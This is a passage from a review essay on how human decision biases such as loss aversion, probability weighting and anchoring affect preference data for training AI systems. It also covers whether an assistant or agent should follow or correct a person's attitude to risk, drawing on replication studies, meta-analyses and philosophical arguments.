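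Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress during the work may change what raters prefer. As an invented example, suppose 60 per cent of calm raters prefer a measured reply to an effusive one, but only 30 per cent of distressed raters do. If half the labels come from distressed raters, the measured reply wins 45 per cent of the time, and the reward model learns to score the effusive reply higher. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't help. The paper offers only a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. Its predictions are worth testing, but building the effect into an observation model would be premature.

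*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether first impressions act as an anchor when people check an AI's work. The 2,784 participants checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, but the researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors. The first three figures were all correct for half the participants and all wrong for the other half. The two groups did not differ meaningfully in how they treated the next seven figures.

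The effort required to reject a figure mattered more. Participants who had to supply the correct value for each figure they rejected missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

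The type of error made the largest difference. Participants caught 82 per cent of misspelt numbers but only 31 per cent of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. If half of all figures are correct and people accept every correct one, an accepted figure is 85 per cent likely to be correct when the possible error is a misspelling, but only 59 per cent likely when it is a misapplied rule. A learner that treated the two acceptances as equally informative would trust the second too much. However, the study can't measure how strongly the suggestions influenced people's answers, because every participant saw one.

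A developer can try to get raters to follow the preference model, rather than changing the model to match the raters. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a delivery game in which each move loses 1 point, a coin adds 1 and reaching the goal adds 50. Suppose a vehicle starts six moves from the goal. Path A goes three moves the wrong way and picks up a coin, scoring −2, while path B goes three moves towards the goal, scoring −3. A rater who compares the points so far prefers A, but one who compares the quality of the decisions prefers B, because it ends three moves from the goal and A ends nine moves away. A learner that assumes the wrong rule will misinterpret the choice, even if the rater makes no mistake.

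The researchers taught participants how points were awarded, then tried to steer them towards comparing paths by one of two rules: which path had earned more points so far, or which showed better decisions. Displaying the relevant totals beside each path brought choices closer to either rule, but a real learner doesn't know the reward and so can't calculate those totals. Training people to apply a rule also brought their choices closer to it. When people were trained on the rule about better decisions, the learner found a reward that led to near-optimal play more often than with untrained raters. It did comparatively poorly when they were trained on the rule about points so far, even though their choices fitted that rule better.

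When the researchers trained people in one game and tested them in another, only the simpler rule about points carried over. They suspect the other rule was too tiring. Rewording the question was the easiest intervention, but it had a significant effect only for some rules in some settings.

The researchers set the reward themselves, so they could check each observation model directly against people's choices. They did not test for risk aversion or other biases, though they think similar training might work for models that include these biases. With real preferences, raters trained to apply a formula may report the formula's result instead of what they want.

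## Which biases are robust enough to build in, and with what numbers?

Many of the models described so far borrow their numbers from the 25 students whom Tversky and Kahneman tested, or refit them to a single experiment. Before building a bias into an observation model, a designer should ask four questions about it:

- Replication: do new experiments find the bias again?
- Size: do we know how strong it is in a typical person?
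- Transfer: does an estimate from one person or task hold for others?
- Formula: does some equation turn the bias into a probability for each choice?

CPT supplies formulas for loss aversion and probability weighting, so the doubts about these biases mostly concern their size and transfer.

### The 1979 questions, asked again

Kahneman and Tversky based the original prospect theory on the answers of students and university staff, with at most 141 people per question. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) put 17 of their 20 questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the sums of money.

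Most of the theory's evidence comes from pairs of choices, as in Allais's example. In the combined data, 12 of the 13 pairs showed the predicted pattern. The effects were usually weaker than in 1979, and 77 per cent of the results for single questions in single countries were below the original figure.

One test of the reflection effect, in which people's preference between two gambles reverses when the gains become losses, replicated in only 16 per cent of countries. People were almost evenly split on both of its questions, so there was no clear majority preference to reverse. Another test of the effect replicated in 63 per cent of countries, and the other patterns, including the overweighting of small probabilities, appeared in every country. On three questions, the paid participants leaned the opposite way from what prospect theory predicts. Annotators are usually paid too, so a learner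 shouldn't assume that they reverse their preferences between gains and losses.

Ruggeri and colleagues report that prospect theory can account for 91 per cent of the choices, but someone answering a pair of questions like Allais's at random would fit the theory 75 per cent of the time, because only one of the four possible combinations of answers contradicts it. A more impressive result is that 47 per cent of the answers fitted prospect theory but not expected utility, while 9 per cent fitted neither.

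The patterns also describe groups better than individuals. Most commonly, a person showed the distinctive prospect-theory pattern on five of the 13 pairs. A learner that applied the whole theory to everyone would therefore often be wrong about a particular person, even though the theory replicates well. The study provides no values for λ, α or γ, because it tested only the direction of people's choices.

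### How much more do losses weigh?

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collects 607 estimates of the loss aversion coefficient λ from 150 papers. It estimates the mean at 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that it lies between 1.820 and 2.102. This range excludes 1, which would mean no loss aversion, and also Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimate of 2.25.

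The range is narrow because it describes only the mean. According to the 2021 working paper, the values from different papers have a standard deviation of about 0.74. Under the model Brown and colleagues prefer, 95 per cent of papers would have a λ between about 0.9 and 3.8. The study features they recorded, such as participant type and the form of the utility function, explained only 14 per cent of the variation.

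The average λ also depends on whether researchers report the mean or the median of their participants. Brown and colleagues had both figures for the same group in 85 cases. The means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. A few people with extreme values pull a mean upwards, so the median better describes a typical person. Values in unpublished papers were about 0.27 lower than in published ones, although this difference could be due to chance.

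Other reviews found less loss aversion. Neumann and Böckenholt's 2014 analysis of brand choices gave a λ of 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model. In 2018, Walasek, Mullett and Stewart refitted a single version of CPT to the original data from 17 articles and got an average of 1.31. Using one formula makes the numbers easier to compare, but 17 articles is a small sample and their results varied widely. The reviews support a typical λ between 1.3 and 2, which is a wide range for a designer.

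Suppose someone has a linear value function and faces an even chance of losing $100. With λ = 2.25, they would accept only if they could win at least $225. With λ = 1.955 they would need about $196, and with λ = 1.3 they would need $130. If they turn down an even bet to win $160 or lose $100, a learner that assumes λ = 1.955 can explain the refusal by loss aversion alone. A learner that assumes λ = 1.3 values the bet at 0.5 × 160 − 0.5 × 130 = $15, so it has to attribute the refusal to a mistake or to some other dislike of the bet.

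A designer who copies λ from a paper must also copy the exponents and the unit of money. If gains and losses have different exponents, λ depends on the unit. For example, take someone with an exponent of 0.8 for gains, an exponent of 1 for losses and a λ of 2 when amounts are in dollars. If we express the same preferences in cents, λ becomes

2 × 100^0.8 / 100 ≈ 0.8

The person now looks loss-tolerant, although their choices haven't changed. Brown and colleagues' data include 112 estimates from power functions that allow different exponents for gains and losses. Using the same exponent for both, as researchers often do to separate λ from curvature, also avoids this problem.

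### When losses don't loom larger

Some researchers doubt that loss aversion is a general trait. Gal and Rucker argued in 2018 that much of the evidence has other explanations, such as inertia. Someone who won't swap a mug for a pen of equal value may hate losing the mug, or may just see no reason to bother. Yechiam re-examined the early studies in 2019 and found little sign of loss aversion for small sums. *The case against loss aversion* (Collins, 2019) reviews these criticisms. Collins thinks the evidence from risky bets may be stronger than the evidence from swaps, but concludes that loss aversion typically appears only under certain conditions, including substantial stakes.

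Mrkva and colleagues replied in 2020 with evidence of loss aversion even for small amounts. Critics answered that such studies may use methods that favour finding loss aversion. The two sides disagree mostly about when people are loss-averse, so there is more reason to doubt that an estimate of λ transfers to new settings than to doubt that loss aversion exists.

The other bets on offer can also change λ. In 2015, Walasek and Stewart varied the ranges of gains and losses that different groups of people saw, and loss aversion disappeared or reversed as they had predicted. A loss of $15 seems unusually bad when most of the losses on offer are below $10, but mild when many are above $30. Other researchers objected that the groups' values of λ came from different gambles. But even when only the gambles that the groups had in common were compared, people's willingness to accept them still depended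 strongly on the context. An assistant that estimates λ from one menu of options may therefore need a different value for another menu.

Studies disagree about which groups are more loss-averse. In Brown and colleagues' data, studies of the general population gave higher estimates of λ than studies of students. Chapman and colleagues reported the opposite in 2024. About half of Americans in representative surveys weighed gains more than losses, compared with about a quarter of students. Given this conflict, a designer shouldn't adjust λ for a user's age or education.

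### Stated odds and experienced odds

For gambles with stated odds, the typical γ seems fairly well established at 0.6 to 0.7, since the 1992 estimates and Abdellaoui's agree closely.

People usually behave differently when they learn the odds by experience than when they read them. In 2004, Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev had some people read a description of two options and others learn about them by sampling their payoffs. Those who sampled chose as if they gave rare outcomes too little weight, the opposite of the usual CPT pattern.

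Small samples explain part of this. Someone who draws seven times from an option with a 10 per cent chance of a prize has a 0.9^7 ≈ 48 per cent chance of never seeing the prize. If they then ignore it, they may be responding sensibly to the evidence they have. A learner that used the true 10 per cent would wrongly infer probability weighting or indifference to the prize. It should use the frequencies the person saw, if it has a record of them.

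But a small sample can't explain every case. The people who watched Kwon and colleagues' videos saw the unstable tower stand one time in five, which was its true rate, and most still chose the stable tower.

Less is known about whether learning from experience changes loss aversion, because few studies of such learning have used gambles that mix gains and losses. *Is there a Description-Experience Gap in Loss Aversion?* (Busch and Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the available data and found no credible difference in loss aversion between gambles people learned about from experience and gambles described to them.

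### The same pattern without risk

*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) questions whether probability weighting and loss aversion have much to do with risk. Oprea asked people to value sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and 10 were empty. Under the lottery rule, a participant would get the contents of one box drawn at random. Under the other rule, which Oprea calls the lottery's mirror, they would get the average of all the boxes, $22.50 for certain.

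Valuing a mirror at anything but the average of its boxes is a mistake, whatever someone's attitude to risk. Yet the 184 participants in the main experiment undervalued mirrors with many full boxes and overvalued those with few. This pattern was about 97 per cent as strong in mirrors as in lotteries. Apparent loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong, even though nobody who made loss-averse choices could lose anything from a mirror. People who showed these patterns strongly in lotteries also tended to show them strongly in mirrors (correlation 0.62).

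Oprea concludes that both patterns are largely mistakes people make when an option is hard to value. Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues argue in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (2025) that the experiment itself was confusing. Three-quarters of the participants got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the rest, the median valuation of the mirrors was correct, while the median valuation of the lotteries followed prospect theory. The research blog Data Colada, which presented some of these analyses, adds that 21 per cent of participants valued a clearly worse option above a better one, for example 10 per cent of $25 above 90 per cent of $25. About 3 per cent did so in earlier experiments.

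Careless answers alone can look like probability weighting. Suppose three-quarters of people value every lottery at its expected value, and the rest pick an amount between $0 and $25 at random, which averages $12.50. The average valuations are then:

- 10 per cent chance of $25: 0.75 × 2.50 + 0.25 × 12.50 = $5, as if the chance were 20 per cent
- 90 per cent chance of $25: 0.75 × 22.50 + 0.25 × 12.50 = $20, as if the chance were 80 per cent

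With γ = 0.61, the CPT formula gives a 10 per cent chance a weight of 19 per cent and a 90 per cent chance a weight of 71 per cent. Careless answers from a quarter of the participants could produce all the apparent overweighting of the small chance and about half of the underweighting of the large one.

In a simple choice between two options, random answers push the result towards an even split, so they can't create a preference for long shots. Data Colada reports that Wu ran such a test and found that people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones in lotteries, but found no such difference in mirrors. However, Oprea cites a 2023 experiment by Vieider in which two-option choices between mirrors were nearly identical to choices between lotteries.

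Oprea replied in 2025 that the critics' result depends on using medians for the participants who made no comprehension errors. This objection has some merit, because a median can be exactly right even if nearly half the group badly misjudges the mirrors. In *Reply to Data Colada*, he also denies having rejected prospect theory, which he treats as a description of what people choose.

*Caution in the Face of Complexity* (de Clippel, Moscariello and colleagues, 2025) also provides evidence that complexity affects choice. People undervalued options they found complex, even in visual perception tasks. The effect was stronger in people who disliked unknown odds, as in Ellsberg's example. But this caution can't explain the whole pattern in Oprea's data, because his participants overvalued unlikely gains.

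Asking people how sure they are of a choice might help to separate mistakes from attitudes to risk. Bernheim and colleagues tested in 2026 whether such doubts reliably identify choices that people could improve. But the question is easy to misread, and *Note on When are Decisions Improvable*, a response to their study, distinguishes being sure that a choice is the best one from being sure of winning the lottery's prize. A learner that mistook doubt about winning for doubt about the choice would give less weight to every choice of a long shot.

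The dispute is unresolved, but a γ estimated from one kind of question may be wrong for another, even if both describe the same gamble. Oprea found that changing how people were asked for valuations affected their answers about four times as much as removing the risk did.

### Anchors and overconfidence

Anchoring has one of the best replication records in psychology when people consider a specific number before estimating a quantity. The Many Labs project, which repeated 13 classic findings with more than 6,000 people in 2014, included four such questions and found strong anchoring in all of them. In one, people guessed the population of Chicago after reading either that it was above 200,000 or that it was below 5 million.

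Researchers measure the strength of anchoring with an index:

index = (median guess after high anchor − median guess after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

The anchoring index is the difference between the median guesses divided by the difference between the anchors. If anchors of 200 and 600 lead to median guesses of 300 and 460, the index is 160 / 400 = 0.4. An index of 0 means the anchor has no effect, and 1 means guesses move as far as the anchor does. The index averaged about 0.5 in Jacowitz and Kahneman's 1995 study, but their participants knew little about the quantities. A rater who has just read a chatbot's answer knows much more about what they are judging, so a designer shouldn't copy this value into a model of ratings.

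Numbers that happen to be nearby seem to matter much less. In 2008, Critcher and Gilovich reported that people expected to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. Shanks and colleagues tried to reproduce such effects in 2020 and found no convincing evidence of them, so a learner has no good reason to model every number on a rater's screen.

Overconfidence needs more care because the word covers three errors. In 2008, Moore and Healy distinguished overestimation (thinking you did better than you did), overplacement (wrongly thinking you did better than others) and overprecision (being too sure that your beliefs are accurate).

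Overestimation and overplacement often move in opposite directions. Suppose people expect a score of 6 out of 10 before they take a quiz. Afterwards, they have some idea of how they did but know less about everyone else. Their estimate of their own score is three-quarters the true score and one-quarter the 6 they expected. Their estimate of other people's scores gives the two equal weight:

| Quiz | True score, for everyone | Estimate of own score | Estimate of others' scores |
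|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Easy | 10 | 9 | 8 |

On the hard quiz, people overestimate their score but think they did worse than others. On the easy quiz, they underestimate their score but think they did better than others. No fixed correction for "overconfidence" could be right in both cases.

Overprecision is more persistent, and it matters most when raters state how sure they are of a comparison. But its size depends heavily on the question, so a designer has to measure it on similar questions with known answers.

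### Does a person have one attitude to risk?

Two studies published in 2017 suggest that an assistant can't measure someone's risk aversion in one task and use the number everywhere. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues gave about 1,500 adults a large set of questionnaires and behavioural tasks. People's answers to different questionnaires about their own risk-taking agreed reasonably well and were fairly stable over time. Their results on the behavioural tasks agreed only weakly with each other or with the questionnaires. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues compared six of the behavioural methods and found that the same person could look cautious in one and bold in another. Fitting cumulative prospect theory to the choices didn't remove the inconsistency.

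Oprea found a correlation of 0.62 between people's behavior in two tasks with the same format, even though one of them involved no risk. In the 2017 studies, all the tasks involved risk, but people behaved differently when the format changed. Measures of risk attitude may therefore partly reflect how people deal with a particular kind of question. Careless answers could also have produced some of Oprea's correlation.

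Self-descriptions are more consistent, but no established formula turns "I am a cautious person" into a value of λ or γ. People may also describe themselves consistently and still be wrong about what they would do.

### The verdicts

| Bias | Replicates? | Size known? | Transfers? | Formula? | Build it in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion for money | Yes, but disputed for small sums | λ of about 1.3 to 2 | Poorly | Yes | Yes, with a wide range for λ |
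| Probability weighting, stated odds | Yes | γ of about 0.6 to 0.7, perhaps exaggerated by careless answers | Varies with the type of question | Yes | Yes, for similar questions |
| Probability weighting, odds learned by experience | Often reverses | No | No | Yes, but no agreed γ | No; use the frequencies the person saw |
| Reversal between gains and losses | In part | No | Varies between questions | Yes, given a reference point | Only if data support the reference point |
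| Anchoring on a number just considered | Yes | For factual guesses | Unclear for ratings | Weighted average | Yes, after measuring the weight |
| Anchoring on incidental numbers | Not reliably | No | No | No | No |
| Overprecision | Yes | Varies with the question | Within similar questions | Rescaled confidence | Yes, after measuring it |
| Overestimation and overplacement | Yes, but the direction changes | No | No | Depends on difficulty | No fixed correction |

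### Choosing numbers for a learner

With no data about a user, a learner has to start from population averages. A sensible prior for the loss-aversion parameter λ would be centred between 1.5 and 2 and include values from below 1 to almost 4. Fixing λ at 2.25 for everyone would make the learner too confident in a number that is probably too high. The probability-weighting parameter γ could start at about 0.65 for gambles with stated odds. For odds learned by experience, a safer starting value is 1, which means no distortion.

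Fitting λ to an individual can take very little data or a great deal, depending on how consistent the person is. Suppose the learner offers even bets to win some amount or lose $100, with the winnings set so that the person is close to indifferent. If the value function is linear, the standard error of λ after n choices is about

1 / (25 × β × √n)

A standard error of 0.1 takes 16 choices if β = 0.1 per dollar and 400 if β = 0.02. These figures are optimistic because they assume that β is known and that the learner can find bets the person is nearly indifferent about. If α and γ are unknown too, the learner needs many more choices and more varied gambles, such as the 165 that Gonzalez and Wu used.

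The learner can combine the prior with the person's own choices. Say 16 choices with β = 0.02 suggest a λ of 1.2, with a standard error of 0.5. If λ varies between people with a mean of 1.96 and a standard deviation of 0.74, the person's own data should get a weight of

0.74² / (0.74² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.69

The combined estimate is 0.69 × 1.2 + 0.31 × 1.96 ≈ 1.4. The 0.74 measures differences between papers, and individuals probably differ more, so the person's choices should get somewhat more weight than 0.69.

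A learner can also keep several candidate models and use the person's choices to compare them. This usually takes less data than a precise estimate. Suppose one candidate has λ = 1.31 and the other has λ = 1.955, and the person is offered a bet with equal chances of winning $160 and losing $100. With β = 0.1, the first model predicts that they accept 81 per cent of the time, and the second 14 per cent. If the first is right, about three such choices will typically make it 20 times as probable as the second. With β = 0.02, the predictions are 57 and 41 per cent, and reaching the same ratio takes almost 60 choices.

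The candidate models should include a risk-neutral one and one that explains caution by mistaken beliefs about the odds. Otherwise the learner will settle on whichever version of loss aversion fits best, even if the person isn't loss-averse. Because estimates transfer poorly between tasks, the learner should widen its range of plausible values again whenever it applies them to a new kind of decision.

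## Should an assistant follow or correct a person's attitude to risk?

An accurate model of someone's choices doesn't settle what an assistant should advise, because the same choice can support opposite advice depending on the reason for it. Suppose a person finds an even chance of $100 exactly as good as $35.36 for sure, and somebody offers to buy the gamble for $40. If extra money matters less and less to them, they should sell, and an adviser has nothing to correct. But if they value every dollar equally and give the even chance a weight of only 35 per cent, an adviser who removes the distortion values the gamble at $50 and tells them to keep it.

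Well-chosen questions can sometimes separate the two explanations, and an adviser can correct a mistaken belief about the odds by stating them. It is harder to decide whether to follow or correct someone who knows that the chance is 50 per cent and still gives it a low weight.

### The case for correcting

Decision analysts usually recommend whatever maximises a client's expected utility, and they learn the client's utilities by asking about gambles. Any bias in the answers therefore affects the advice. In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) keep expected utility for the advice but use prospect theory to interpret the answers.

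This can make a large difference. Suppose a patient finds life with chronic pain exactly as good as an operation with a 90 per cent chance of full health and a 10 per cent chance of death. On a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health, expected utility puts life with the pain at 0.90. Under prospect theory, the patient's present state is the reference point, so full health is a gain and death is a loss. If U is the utility of life with the pain, then

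w(0.9) × (1 − U) = λ × w(0.1) × U

With the 1992 estimates, the weights are 0.71 for the gain and 0.17 for the loss, and U is 0.65. If the patient could have an operation with an 80 per cent chance of success, they should refuse it under the uncorrected number but accept it under the corrected one.

Bleichrodt and colleagues propose using corrected utilities when nobody can go through the biases with the client in person. In their experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancy between two ways of asking that should have given the same utilities. This suggests that the corrected numbers describe people's answers better, but it doesn't show that a patient who fears death more than the formula allows is making a mistake. The corrected utility, U, also depends on λ. A λ of 1.3, at the low end of later estimates, gives a U of 0.76, which reverses the advice for any operation with a success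 rate between 65 and 76 per cent.

Another argument for correction starts from small bets. In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin worked out what would follow if diminishing value alone explained people's caution about them. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 at any level of wealth, and they maximise the expected utility of their wealth. A simple version of the argument has four steps:

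1. The person refuses the bet, so the next $110 would add no more utility than the last $100 did. Since each dollar is worth no more than the one before, the top dollar in this $210 range is worth at most 100/110 of the bottom one.
2. The same holds at every level of wealth, so the value of a dollar falls by at least 9 per cent with every extra $210.
3. These reductions compound. All the money in the world would therefore add no more utility than 11 × $210 = $2,310 would if every dollar were worth as much as the next one.
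4. In the other direction, each dollar lost is worth more than the one before. A loss of $1,700 already costs more utility than the total in step 3.

The person should therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,700 or winning a billion. Rabin's more exact calculation lowers the $1,700 to $1,000.

Hardly anyone is that timid, so diminishing value can't be the main reason why people refuse small bets. The real reason, which might be loss aversion, isn't necessarily an error. Expected utility theory rules out being so cautious about small bets while being bold about large ones. But it doesn't specify which attitude should change, as the philosopher Johanna Thoma pointed out in a Global Priorities Institute seminar, *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. Making people bolder about small bets is obviously more sensible than making them refuse the billion, but that judgement comes from outside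 the theory.

### The case for following

The philosopher Lara Buchak denies that a rational person has to judge a gamble by its average. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she gives a gamble with two outcomes the value

utility of the worse outcome + f(p) × extra utility of the better outcome

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and f is a function that differs between people. If f(0.5) is 0.3536, someone who values every dollar equally will find a 50 per cent chance of $100 as good as a certain $35.36. They still believe the chance is 50 per cent, but they care more about what they are certain to get than about a possible improvement. Buchak argues that a person's beliefs and desires don't determine how to make this trade-off, and that rational people can make it differently.

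Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, give an example that makes this view attractive. In one bet on a fair coin, you win 10 or lose 1, and in another you win 1,000,010 or lose 1,000,001. The amounts are in units of utility, so they already allow for the diminishing value of money. Both bets have an expected utility of 4.5, so an expected-utility maximiser must be indifferent between them, yet almost anyone would care which they got. A defender of expected utility can reply that nobody knows what a million units of utility feels like, so we react as if the amounts were dollars. That reply weakens the example, but it doesn't show that rational people must maximise expected utility.

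One objection to Buchak's view is that weights of this kind can lead people to abandon their own plans. For example, someone might plan to gamble if they win a draw, but then win and take the sure $100 instead. Critics see this as proof of irrationality, while a defender can say that such a person needs to commit in advance.

For gains, Buchak's formula is the same as CPT's. A learner could therefore measure someone's weights perfectly and still not know whether to remove them. More choice data of the same kind wouldn't help, because Buchak and the advocates of correction predict the same choices.

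### Is there an undistorted preference to recover?

Correction also assumes that a person still has a definite preference once the bias is removed. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) doubt this in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They argue that economists who correct preferences implicitly picture a rational agent trapped inside each person, with coherent wishes that the person's psychology distorts, and they see no good reason to believe in such an agent. In the example, the person could work out by flawless reasoning that the gamble pays $50 on average, but not how much they should mind ending up with nothing.

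Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, replies that correcting someone's attitude to risk doesn't require assuming an inner rational agent. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. An adviser can ask which attitudes would fit with the other things a person wants, without claiming that the person already holds them. This is a better defence, but several sets of attitudes may fit equally well, so until the person makes up their mind, there may be no fact about what a gamble is worth to them.

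In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel defined welfare in terms of choices alone, without relying on inner preferences. Roughly, one option is better for a person than another if they never choose the other when both are available, however the choice is presented. Suppose someone's certainty equivalent for the even chance of $100 is $35 when a program asks in one way and $50 when it asks in another. A sure $60 is then better for them than the gamble, and a sure $30 is worse, but the standard doesn't rank a sure $40 against the gamble. An assistant could apply this standard without a theory of bias, but it would get no answer in the cases people argue about. To get one, somebody has to set aside some of the choices, which Bernheim and Rangel allow if there is evidence that the person misunderstood their options.

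### Do people take back choices that break the rules?

An assistant has a much better reason to correct a choice if the person would call it a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether people consider their own choices mistakes when they break any of six rules of rational choice. The most important rule here is independence. If you prefer one lottery to another, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion should not change your preference. Allais's choices and probability weighting both break this rule.

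The 110 participants, mainly students, first saw each rule as a pattern of coloured circles that stood for unknown lotteries. They decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose themselves. About 85 per cent adopted each rule and about 10 per cent adopted its opposite, which Nielsen and Rehbeck included to detect people who would accept any rule. The participants then chose between real lotteries that tend to make people break the rules. When a choice conflicted with a rule they had adopted, they saw both on one screen and could change the choice, drop the rule or keep both.

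Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran an online version with 500 people, which tested only independence and its opposite. The table shows what people did about conflicts with some of the rules. Some rows don't add up to 100 because a few people did something else.

| Rule in conflict | Changed their choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Adding an option you don't pick shouldn't change your choice | 78% | 2% | 19% |
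| Transitivity: if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Independence, online | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite of independence, online | 31% | 22% | 41% |

Many later papers cite this study as evidence that breaking the rules of rational choice is a mistake, but the result for all six rules is misleading for an assistant. People mostly corrected themselves on rules that CPT also obeys, at least if the reference point stays fixed, so their corrections don't tell us whether to remove probability weights. Independence does distinguish CPT from expected utility. Online participants adopted it far more often than its opposite (75 against 25 per cent), but when their choices conflicted with a rule they had adopted, they were no more likely to change the choices to fit independence than to fit its opposite.

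The online participants also took a test of whether they stop to check a tempting wrong answer. Those with below-average scores changed their lottery choices to satisfy independence more often than they dropped the rule (36 against 17 per cent), while those with above-average scores did both about equally often (27 and 30 per cent). So changing choices to satisfy the rule is not clearly a sign of careful thought.

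Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data for each rule separately. They found solid evidence for only two rules, transitivity and the rule about added options, that people corrected their choices more often than they did for the opposite rule. They repeated the experiment on added options with 451 new participants and confirmed the original findings, with smaller effects. They suspect that people don't notice when they break the more complicated rules, even when told on screen. If so, the result for independence doesn't show that people reject that rule either.

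How researchers explain the rules may also matter. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts Nielsen and Rehbeck's abstract presentation with a design by Humphrey and Kruse that confronts people directly, and says both involve some "education" or "preaching".

### Does reconsidering make people bolder?

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, broke the independence axiom into simpler steps. They asked 596 Cornell students to choose between imaginary retirement investments, which determined how much they could spend each year from age 65. The same investments appeared in seven formats. For example, one format showed two successive coin tosses, and another showed a single draw with the combined probabilities.

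When a student chose differently in two formats, the program showed both choices together with a question about whether they should be the same. It also showed some matching pairs, so that students couldn't infer from the question that they had made a mistake. The 237 students who came back for a second session revised 46.0 per cent of the conflicting pairs and 1.9 per cent of the matching ones. Over the two sessions, conflicts fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of the number possible.

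One kind of conflict did not become rarer after reflection. Some students' choices for middle age still depended on whether they had first turned down a safe portfolio. This looks like a reference-point effect, but about as many students became more cautious as became bolder, so the simple model that Benjamin and colleagues tried did not explain it.

If the students' caution had mostly come from mistakes, reconsidering should have made them bolder. Their choices did shift slightly towards the riskier options, but when Benjamin and colleagues fitted a model with random errors, the variance of the errors fell by about 70 per cent while average risk aversion showed no clear change. The model assumes that people maximise expected utility, so the result can't show whether the students stopped weighting probabilities. Still, the experiment gives an assistant more reason to correct inconsistent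 choices than to make a cautious person bold.

It is also unclear whether the procedure uncovered the students' preferences or created them. Of the reasons students gave for revising a choice, 45.7 per cent were that the first choice had been a mistake, and 38.4 per cent were that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the rules, but Infante and colleagues could reasonably see the second as support for their own view. Final choices in the two sessions agreed 72.2 per cent of the time, compared with 68.1 per cent for initial choices, so reflection brought people only slightly closer to a stable answer.

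### When is a loss a real cost?

Loss aversion raises a separate problem, because losing can hurt. Suppose someone with a linear value function and a λ of 2.25 refuses an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. If losing $100 would really be as bad for them as gaining $225 would be good, the bet is worth −$12.50 to them and they are right to refuse. If they expect that pain but wouldn't feel it, the bet is worth $50 to them.

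People seem to overestimate how much a loss will hurt. In 2006, Kermer and colleagues found that people expected a loss to affect them more than an equal gain, but when they gambled, losing hurt less than they had predicted. An assistant could therefore take the pain of a loss into account but estimate it from how people felt after earlier losses, rather than from how bad they expect to feel. It should also check for practical reasons to avoid a loss, since someone who refuses to risk $100 they need for rent isn't biased.

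Some losses exist only in the wording of a choice. In a 1981 experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people chose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. When one programme would save 200 people for certain and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72 per cent chose the certain option. When the same results were described as 400 certain deaths or a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, only 22 per cent chose the certain option. The description doesn't change the value of anyone's life, so an assistant shouldn't treat either answer alone as what the person wants.

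Asking people for their reasons may reduce the effect of wording. Benjamin and colleagues cite an experiment by Miller and Fagley in which the difference between the two wordings disappeared when people wrote down reasons for their choice. In three experiments by Sieck and Yates, writing down reasons only reduced the difference. When the choice involves money, an assistant can state what the person would own at the end in each case, then check whether their answer stays the same when the choice is described in gains and losses. If the person stays cautious under every description, the assistant has no evidence that the wording caused the caution.

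### Agents that choose for many people

An adviser leaves the decision to the client, but an AI agent may act without asking. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models for such agents. A proxy agent represents its user and copies their attitude to risk. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets the attitude to risk, or at least limits it, to produce good results.

As an example of a proxy, Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a program that books dinner for two people, Nate and Kate. Each likes a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as a dull one, and each has a 50 per cent chance of a table at the fashionable one. Nate would take the chance, while Kate would book the dull one. Overruling Kate would do little good, since a bad evening is her own affair. But many decisions affect other people, and Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that an agent that copies a reckless user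 may endanger them, and that nobody may be clearly responsible for the harm. They compare AI agents with lawyers, whose profession limits what they may do for a client, and with personal assistants, who largely settle the terms with their employer.

The number of agents matters as well. In her chapter, also called *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma asks on whose behalf an agent acts, which she calls the moral proxy problem. If it acts for its user, its designer should consider one choice at a time, as the user would. If it acts for the company or for society, the designer should consider the combined effect of all the agents' choices. In *How should artificial agents make risky choices on our behalf* (2021), an article for LSE, Thoma applies this to self-driving cars. A single passenger would treat the behaviour of the other cars as fixed, but a designer considering all the cars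 can look for the combination of driving styles that is safest for everybody.

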